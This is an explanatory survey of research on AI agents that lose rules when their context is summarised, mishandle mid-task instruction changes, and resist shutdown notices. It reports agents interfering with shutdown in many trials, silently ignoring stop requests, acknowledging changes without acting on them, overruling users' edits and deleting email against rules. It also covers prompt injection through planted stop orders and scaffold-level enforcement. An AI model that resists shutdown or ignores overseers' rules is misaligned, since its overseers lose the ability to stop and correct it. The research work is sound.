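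When an agent breaks a rule after its context is summarised, the summary may have omitted the rule or the model may have ignored it. An investigator can tell which by reading the exact text the model received before it acted. If the rule is missing, the investigator can restore it and run the model again. Chen did this with GLM-5.1. The model never broke the rules when given the unsummarised history of 5,900 tokens, but broke them 60% of the time when given a summary that omitted them. It stopped when Chen restored the rules to the same summary, so the omission was clearly the cause in this case.

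Both problems appear in the longer histories that Wang and colleagues used. They had gpt-oss-120b choose between an obedient and a disobedient response, so guessing would score about 50%.

| What the model received | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history without the rule | 46.1% | 49.1% | 51.2% |
| Full history with the rule in the first message | 65.1% | 70.7% | 59.2% |
| Summary of that history (Anthropic's prompt) | 58.5% | 53.9% | 54.6% |
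| Summary with the rule added at the end | 98.3% | 94.5% | 93.6% |

In the tool-use setting, compaction reduced obedience by about 7 points. But the model disobeyed the rule a third of the time even with the rule in its full history, so a context window large enough to avoid compaction would not have solved the problem. Two smaller models did hardly better with the rule in the full history than without it. The last row combines a better position with a much shorter text, so it doesn't show which helped more. Chen's agents may have obeyed every rule before compaction partly because their histories were far shorter.

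### Pinning, repeating and enforcing rules

With pinning, the scaffold stores rules separately and copies them word for word into the context after each compaction. In Chen's main tests, pinning reduced violations to zero for all seven models and took up about 47 tokens. It didn't make agents overcautious, since they completed 99% of permitted actions in a separate test.

Wang and colleagues automated the first step. A small model reads each user message and records any lasting rule, and the scaffold adds the record after the summary. This preserved 90% to 95% of rules and raised obedience to 93% to 96%. Adding an instruction to the compaction prompt to preserve rules worked much less well, and kept only 25% to 38% of them in the chat setting.

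Some scaffolds already leave part of the context out of summarisation. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, which the scaffold didn't summarise. Violations rose by 33 to 50 points when the rule arrived in the conversation, a stored memory or a tool's output. The design in *RECAP* keeps the original task instruction word for word, which protects a rule stated there but not one that the user adds later.

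*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that rewriting the context causes the loss, while shortening it doesn't necessarily do so. For instance, agents solved as many tasks when old tool outputs were replaced with placeholders as when the context was summarised. But the worst method in Chen's comparison kept only the most recent messages and rewrote nothing. Avoiding rewriting helps only if the rule is in the part that remains. Saving the full history to a file isn't enough either. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that an agent that doesn't know what was removed has little reason to look for it.

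A rule has to be recognised before it can be pinned. Wang and colleagues' small model did worst on rules about actions, the kind that matters most for control, missing about 12% of them. The list of pinned rules also has to change when users change their minds. The model can't reliably tell whether a change that arrives as ordinary text is genuine, so Chen recommends a separate, trusted channel for changes.

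An agent can still neglect a pinned rule. Gamage proposes restating prohibitions at regular intervals, at least every seven turns for Qwen 3.5 and every ten for Mistral Large 3. This takes little effort, but the intervals come from the rule about bullet points, so they may not suit other rules. Restating a rule also does not make it a hard constraint, as the 13 sessions with deletions in the inbox experiment show.

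Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, recommends checks run by ordinary software. To guard against deletion, the scaffold would reserve space for the rules, check before each step that all of them fit, and stop if they don't. It would also compare every proposed action with the rules before carrying it out. This second check works even if the model has lost, misread or neglected the rule, and it would catch Chu's false permissions if the software consulted the real record of approvals.

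A delete tool that refused to run without the user's approval would have prevented every deletion in the inbox experiment. Software can enforce this approval rule because a deletion is easy to recognise. The rule "Prefer primary sources" takes judgement to apply, so it would probably have to remain an instruction to the model.

Losing a rule doesn't always lead to harm. One of Santos-Grueiro's tests checked whether models would act unsafely, and they proposed no unsafe action in 90 trials. A model may behave well for other reasons, but its overseers then depend on those reasons instead of on their rule.

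### What no summary can preserve

Even a perfect summariser has to choose what to keep before it knows what the agent will need. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) proves that this choice is equivalent to a standard problem in communication theory. Alice sees the history and sends Bob one message. Bob then receives a question and must answer it using only that message. For any set of questions and any permitted error rate, the shortest adequate summary is exactly as long as Alice's shortest adequate message.

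Suppose staff may close any combination of a hospital's 64 corridors to a delivery robot, and the robot later needs the complete list of closures. There are 2<sup>64</sup> possible combinations, so a summary that always preserves the list needs 64 bits, one for each corridor.

A method that can only keep or delete the original notices needs more bits. If each notice takes 6 bits, enough to name one of 64 corridors, the method needs 64 × 6 = 384 bits when every corridor is closed. A smaller set of notices can't stand for "all closed", because it must already stand for a different combination of closed corridors.

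More generally, to record exactly which *N* items out of *U* are on a list, a summary needs at least

$$\log_2\binom{U}{N}\ \text{bits}$$

in the worst case. Tirmazi and colleagues compared a deployed system with the theory by giving Anthropic's compaction service, running Claude Opus 4.8, a list of 15,000 web addresses. They stated in the compaction prompt that the summary would be used only to tell whether a given address was on the list. The summaries contained about 14,000 bits, less than one per address, and the model then answered 50.5% to 55.5% of questions wrongly. Guessing would do as well. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure for this purpose, would have erred on about a third of the questions at the same size. With the whole list in its context, the model erred on 2%.

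These limits matter for long lists, such as thousands of addresses that an agent must never email, but they don't explain why summaries lose "ask before deleting", which is only a few words long. Later compactions can't recover an address that an earlier summary left out, and pinning the whole list would fill much of the context again. The scaffold can instead keep the list in a database and check it before sending each email, so the list doesn't have to be in the model's context.

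## Experiments on changed instructions and shutdown notices during a task

An instruction can also reach an agent's context intact and still fail to change what the agent does. The agent may not notice the message, may notice it but keep working from the old situation, or may understand it but put its task first. Each of these faults needs a different repair. For example, if a nurse redirects a delivery robot from Ward 6 to Ward 7 and it still arrives at Ward 6, it may not have noticed the new instruction, it may have answered "Ward 7" without replacing its route, or it may have ranked the first delivery higher.

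### Additions, revisions and retractions

Some messages only help the agent do what the user wants. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents use such messages with InterruptBench, a set of 165 tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. The agent began with an incomplete or mistaken request. The user's message arrived once the agent had taken 60% as many steps as it took in an earlier run without the message. The message was an addition that supplied a missing detail, a revision that corrected an error, or a retraction that dropped a requirement.

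These are the results for additions:

| Model | Success without the message | Success with it | Extra text written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% | 20% |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% | 13% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 22% | 3% |

All six models used the new information, and most of the improvement came within ten actions of the message. The number of actions hardly changed, so the agents' extra work was mostly writing more text rather than starting again. They did the most extra work on tasks they still failed. Depending on the model, only one to five of the 165 tasks succeeded without the message but failed with it.

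Revisions mattered most, because an agent that kept following the mistaken request almost never succeeded. Opus 4.5 still succeeded more than 50% of the time. Agents that never received a retraction did better, since a result that meets the withdrawn requirement may also meet the remaining ones.

Opus 4.5 would probably have failed some of the remaining 45% of tasks even without the interruption. Zou and colleagues compared agents that received the message with agents that never did, not with agents that had the full request from the start, so their results don't show how many failures the interruption caused.

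In another test, the user supplied the necessary details in up to three messages. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 5% of tasks with no messages, 21% with one and 42% with all three. DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate fell from 21.2% after the second message to 20.6% after the third. This drop amounts to a single task, so it is weak evidence for Zou and colleagues' suggestion that later updates can interfere with earlier ones.

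An agent can accept a change without carrying it out. In one case, an agent was comparing the walking and driving times to a university. It had entered a starting point on the map and requested directions when the user told it to start from Randyland, an art attraction, instead. In the failed run, the agent could acknowledge the new starting point but leave the old one in the "From" field, so it reported times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it changed the field and requested the directions again. A user who saw only the acknowledgement would have thought the agent had complied in both runs.

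### When the user changes the work itself

In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that developers changed the code themselves in 59% of recorded sessions with coding agents. They then tested nine models on 200 software repairs. When an agent reached the relevant code, a simulated user made a small, plausible edit that conflicted with the repair and sent a message about it. This could happen up to three times.

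The edits lowered the average success rate by 7.7 percentage points. GPT 5.5 lost 1.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. MiniMax M2.7 fell from third place to eighth. A model's performance when working alone is therefore a poor predictor of its performance when a user joins in.

Tan and colleagues separated the edit from the message for four of the models:

| Model | Message only | Edit only | Both |
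|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | +2.5 | −4.0 | −1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.0 | −9.5 | −12.0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +3.0 | −2.5 | −3.0 |

A message about the edit helped only GLM 5.1, which suggests that noticing the edit wasn't the agents' only difficulty. Interruption alone doesn't explain the losses either, because edits that fitted the repair changed the average success rate of seven models by only 0.1 points.

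The researchers also examined runs in which an agent failed a repair that it had managed without the edits. In 63.3% of them, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. The agent may have overlooked it, or seen it and deferred to the user. Opus 4.8 kept the conflicting code in only 17.2% of its failures. More often, it replaced the code with something else that was wrong.

An agent can score high on this test without being easy to control. Success means passing the software tests, so the agent has to undo or work around what the user has just done. In a sample of runs, GPT 5.5 acted against the user's final edit 90% of the time. That is useful if the edit was a slip, but if the user made it on purpose, the agent is overruling them. Asking the user would often be the best response, and Tan and colleagues propose training agents to ask when they need clarification.

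### Picking up after a break

An agent that handles an interruption well may still resume badly. *ContinuityBench* stops agents partway through tasks from three existing benchmarks, then has them continue from the same point. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, the average success rate fell from 41.7% to 28.0%. The lower average includes agents that resumed with no record of their earlier work, which would be expected to hurt performance. Other agents received either a summary or a summary with the full history of actions. Those given only the summary did better in 11 of 18 comparisons. This is close to an even split, but it suggests that adding the full history does not reliably help.

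*Handoff Debt* (2026) names the extra effort an agent needs when it takes over an interrupted coding task with inadequate notes. This effort, like the simulated drones' crashes after an override, may make overseers hesitate to intervene.

A user's question can make an agent abandon an unfinished task. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) tested five voice agents that a user interrupted while they were reporting results. Their instructions required them to resume afterward. On average, they returned to the report 74% of the time after a request to pause, but only 49% of the time after a question. Every agent answered the question, so they had all registered the interruption, but they often lost track of the unfinished report, much as people lose their place in a sequence of steps after a brief interruption. An overseer who interrupts with a question could therefore miss a warning later in the report.

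### Notices that would end the task

A shutdown notice differs from these messages because the agent can't both comply and finish the task. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports the best-known experiments, which comprised more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The agent solved simple maths problems and used a command to request each one. Partway through, it received a notice that the next request would shut it down. The researchers counted the agent as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and went on to further problems.

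*Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when nobody had told them to allow it. An instruction in the user's message to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the message added that the instruction applied even if the task was unfinished, and to 2% when the message also gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

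Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, the text that a developer puts ahead of the conversation. This happened even though companies generally train models to give the system prompt more authority than a user's message, and nobody has established why. Across all the versions that told models not to interfere, the highest rate of resistance was 97%.

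Putting a stop rule in the most authoritative place may make the model less likely to obey it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) concludes that an instruction, however firm its wording, is "only another consideration the model weighs". A hard constraint, which the model could not weigh against other considerations, would have to be part of the scaffold.

### Does unclear priority explain the resistance?

A Google DeepMind team repeated the experiment with small changes and read the written reasoning of the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team's paper, argues that the model was trying to finish what it saw as its main job rather than to survive. The user had asked for answers to all the problems, and the shutdown would prevent the model from submitting them.

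The team varied what the model was told and when the notice came:

| Version | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown comes before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the notice comes after the task | 100% |

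Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. With the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs each.

Google DeepMind counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, including an attempt to submit the answers early or save them. The 7% compliance rate therefore doesn't mean that the model resisted 93% of the time. Schlatter and colleagues counted only successful interference, so the two sets of rates can't be compared directly.

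The new wording specified which instruction had priority and also told the model to comply by continuing to request problems, so either change could have contributed to the rise from 84% to 100%. Gemini had sometimes done nothing, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the clearer directions on how to comply.

The last row is stronger evidence about the task's role. The model received its original instructions but had already submitted its answers, so complying would not have kept it from finishing the task. A strong general desire to keep running should have caused some resistance there too. The team says a mild preference for survival may exist, but considers this set-up too noisy to measure it.

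Readers of the reply disputed how ambiguous the original instructions were. One compared the experiment to a maths quiz in which few students, having been told to let someone take their pen, would hide it. The researchers answered that an escape room was a better comparison, since the problems were trivially easy and the warning was sudden and dramatic. A player who hears that taking the key will end the game may assume this is part of the puzzle. Gemini had produced similar speculation in 33% of the runs where it didn't comply at once, and in 89% of such runs when it had been told in advance to allow shutdown.

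Another reader argued that clearer instructions don't fix the underlying problem, because the model still recognises that a shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal and merely gives an explicit order more weight. People can't write an explicit order against every harmful shortcut. One of the researchers replied that a goal taken from the prompt is much less worrying than a lasting goal of the model's own, because people can change the prompt. The reader thought this distinction mattered less, since almost any goal gives an agent the same reason to avoid being stopped.

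### The original researchers' answer and a replication

Schlatter and colleagues attribute the resistance to incomplete tasks in their paper's title, so the two groups largely agree about the cause. They differ more on how far clear wording solves the problem. Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of trials under Schlatter and colleagues' strongest wording. Google DeepMind tested that group's clarified prompts in its own version of the experiment and found them less effective than the prompts it had written itself. Both findings suggest that the result depends on the exact wording.

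Schlatter and colleagues work with the nonprofit Palisade Research. Its December 2025 fundraising appeal, *Help keep AI under human control*, suggests that current training produces models that "go hard" at tasks and are therefore harder to interrupt. The appeal also concedes that most experiments of this kind are existence proofs, which show that a model can behave in a certain way but reveal much less about when and why it does.

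The group's earlier tests had produced some evidence that models resist shutdown in order to survive, since resistance increased when a model was warned that it would never run again. But the researchers thought that models had probably recognised this scenario as fictional, and Google DeepMind's version with a replacement model produced no resistance.

A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, repeated both experiments with o4-mini. When the system prompt included the instruction to allow shutdown, the model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in the original. With prompts modelled on Google DeepMind's, it resisted in none of 100 runs. The true rate could still be as high as about 3%, so the replication confirms a large reduction but can't show that the behaviour has disappeared.

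Palisade Research later demonstrated shutdown resistance on a physical robot controlled by a language model. In simulated trials of that set-up, explicit instructions to allow shutdown again reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it.

### How much the results support

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* examines whether such results support the fear that people will be unable to shut down an AI whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. It accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, and that future ones probably will too. It gives four reasons for not going further:

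- The models were doing maths problems, and finishing them would have harmed nobody.
- The evidence comes from a single study of a single task.
- Once models had instructions to allow shutdown, the problem lay largely with Grok 4.
- Clearer instructions removed the resistance in Google DeepMind's tests.

The first reason is the strongest, because a model that ignores a notice to finish a quiz may still stop when it understands that people are in danger. The third is weaker than it looks, because o4-mini also resisted shutdown in almost a quarter of the original trials, despite an instruction to allow it. The second is partly out of date, given the robot demonstration and a newer set of tests, described below.

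The fourth gives developers something useful to do, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* recommends that people state shutdown requests clearly and explain them. People can't always do this in an emergency. Summer Yue's "STOP OPENCLAW" included no explanation, and a person watching an agent delete their email has no time to write out priorities for it. The wording that worked best in these experiments was in place before the notice arrived, so developers would have to supply it in advance.

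### Newer models and requests they can verify

The rates for o3, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are for models released in 2025 and don't describe current ones. The most recent large test is *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026), which took recordings of agents at work, cut them off at various points, and inserted a request to stop. It tested seven newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, Anthropic's Fable 5 and xAI's Grok 4.6, in 63,000 trials.

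An agent that reads "stop" mid-task has to consider whether the text comes from its overseer. Someone else may have planted it in a file or web page, an attack called prompt injection. The researchers therefore told the agents whom to trust and gave them a way to check the digital signature on a request. The agents could stop, postpone, refuse or check the signature first.

With these arrangements, agents failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on a set of software repairs, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% in recordings of real developers' sessions. Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmark sets without any way to verify the request, and in some command-line tasks they planted a false order to stop in the data that the agent read. The results on Terminal-Bench 2 were:

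| Model | Didn't stop, verification available | Didn't stop, no verification | Stopped for a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

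Without verification, a model that stops readily for its overseer tends to stop for a stranger too. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed most planted orders, while Fable 5 ignored nearly all of them but also ignored almost a quarter of the genuine ones. With verification, Fable 5 obeyed every genuine request in this set. As in Google DeepMind's experiment, some of the improvement may come from telling the model how to comply, because the arrangements that included a signature also gave the agents an explicit command for stopping.

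These low rates don't show that newer models would leave a shutdown mechanism alone, because the agents in ShutdownMod had no mechanism to interfere with. They could ignore a request, but they had no chance to prevent it from being sent. Biyani and colleagues note that an agent that persuaded its overseer never to make a request would get a perfect score.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other models rated how much each transcript looked like an evaluation, from 0 to 1. The benchmark transcripts scored about 0.95 or higher. The developers' sessions scored 0.79 even with the shutdown request included, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use, so these sessions are probably the better guide to ordinary work. In them, four of the seven models always complied, but Qwen 3.8 continued after 18.2% of plain requests to stop.

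### Unnoticed, misapplied or outranked

When verification was unavailable, agents carried on without mentioning the request in 77% of non-compliant responses. They seldom refused openly, so a monitor that searches for refusals would miss most of the failures. The agents may have overlooked the request, but their silence doesn't prove it. The benchmark tests also usually gave agents only a single response in which to comply, so some may have been about to stop.

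The effect of wording is more informative. On the software repairs without verification, agents ignored 0.9% of messages saying that a human overseer had ordered a halt, but 20.6% of messages saying that the agent had nearly used up its budget and must stop. Both kinds arrived in the same way, so if agents had just been missing messages, they should have missed the two about equally often, unless the wording made one much more noticeable. In roughly one trial in 200, the agent certainly noticed the message, because it checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine, but it still didn't stop.

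Other agents accepted the request but took the wrong action, like the agent that acknowledged Randyland and left the map unchanged. In 18.5% of non-compliant responses in the developers' sessions, the agent agreed to stop but used the command for postponing. A few treated the request as a deadline. After the budget warning, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget."

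The main evidence that models can put a task ahead of an instruction is Google DeepMind's comparison, in which the same models always complied once the task was finished. ShutdownMod adds some support. Depending on the set of tasks, 12% to 26% of non-compliant responses gave the task's priority as the reason, and others said that the work was nearly done. These stated reasons are weaker evidence than the comparison, because a model's explanation needn't match what caused its behaviour. On the software repairs, DeepSeek V4 Pro ignored 1.6% of requests near the start of a recording and 6.1% near the end. Simon expected a similar loss of sensitivity in animals as the drive behind an activity grows.

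Another explanation is doubt about who sent the request. This was the most common stated reason on Terminal-Bench 2, at 38.6%, and most of these responses came from Qwen 3.8. Few of the doubting agents used the signature check that could have resolved their doubt. In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what a person wants from an order to stop only if it believes the order came from that person.

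An overseer can often narrow down the cause of a single failure by comparing what the agent says with what it is doing. If the delivery robot sets off for Ward 6 after the nurse has redirected it to Ward 7, she can ask where it is going without mentioning Ward 7. If it answers "Ward 6", it may have missed the change or rejected it, and its log should show whether her message arrived. If it answers "Ward 7" while its planned route still ends at Ward 6, it has failed to update the route. To find out whether the robot put the delivery ahead of her instruction, the staff can repeat the redirection when it has no parcel to deliver.
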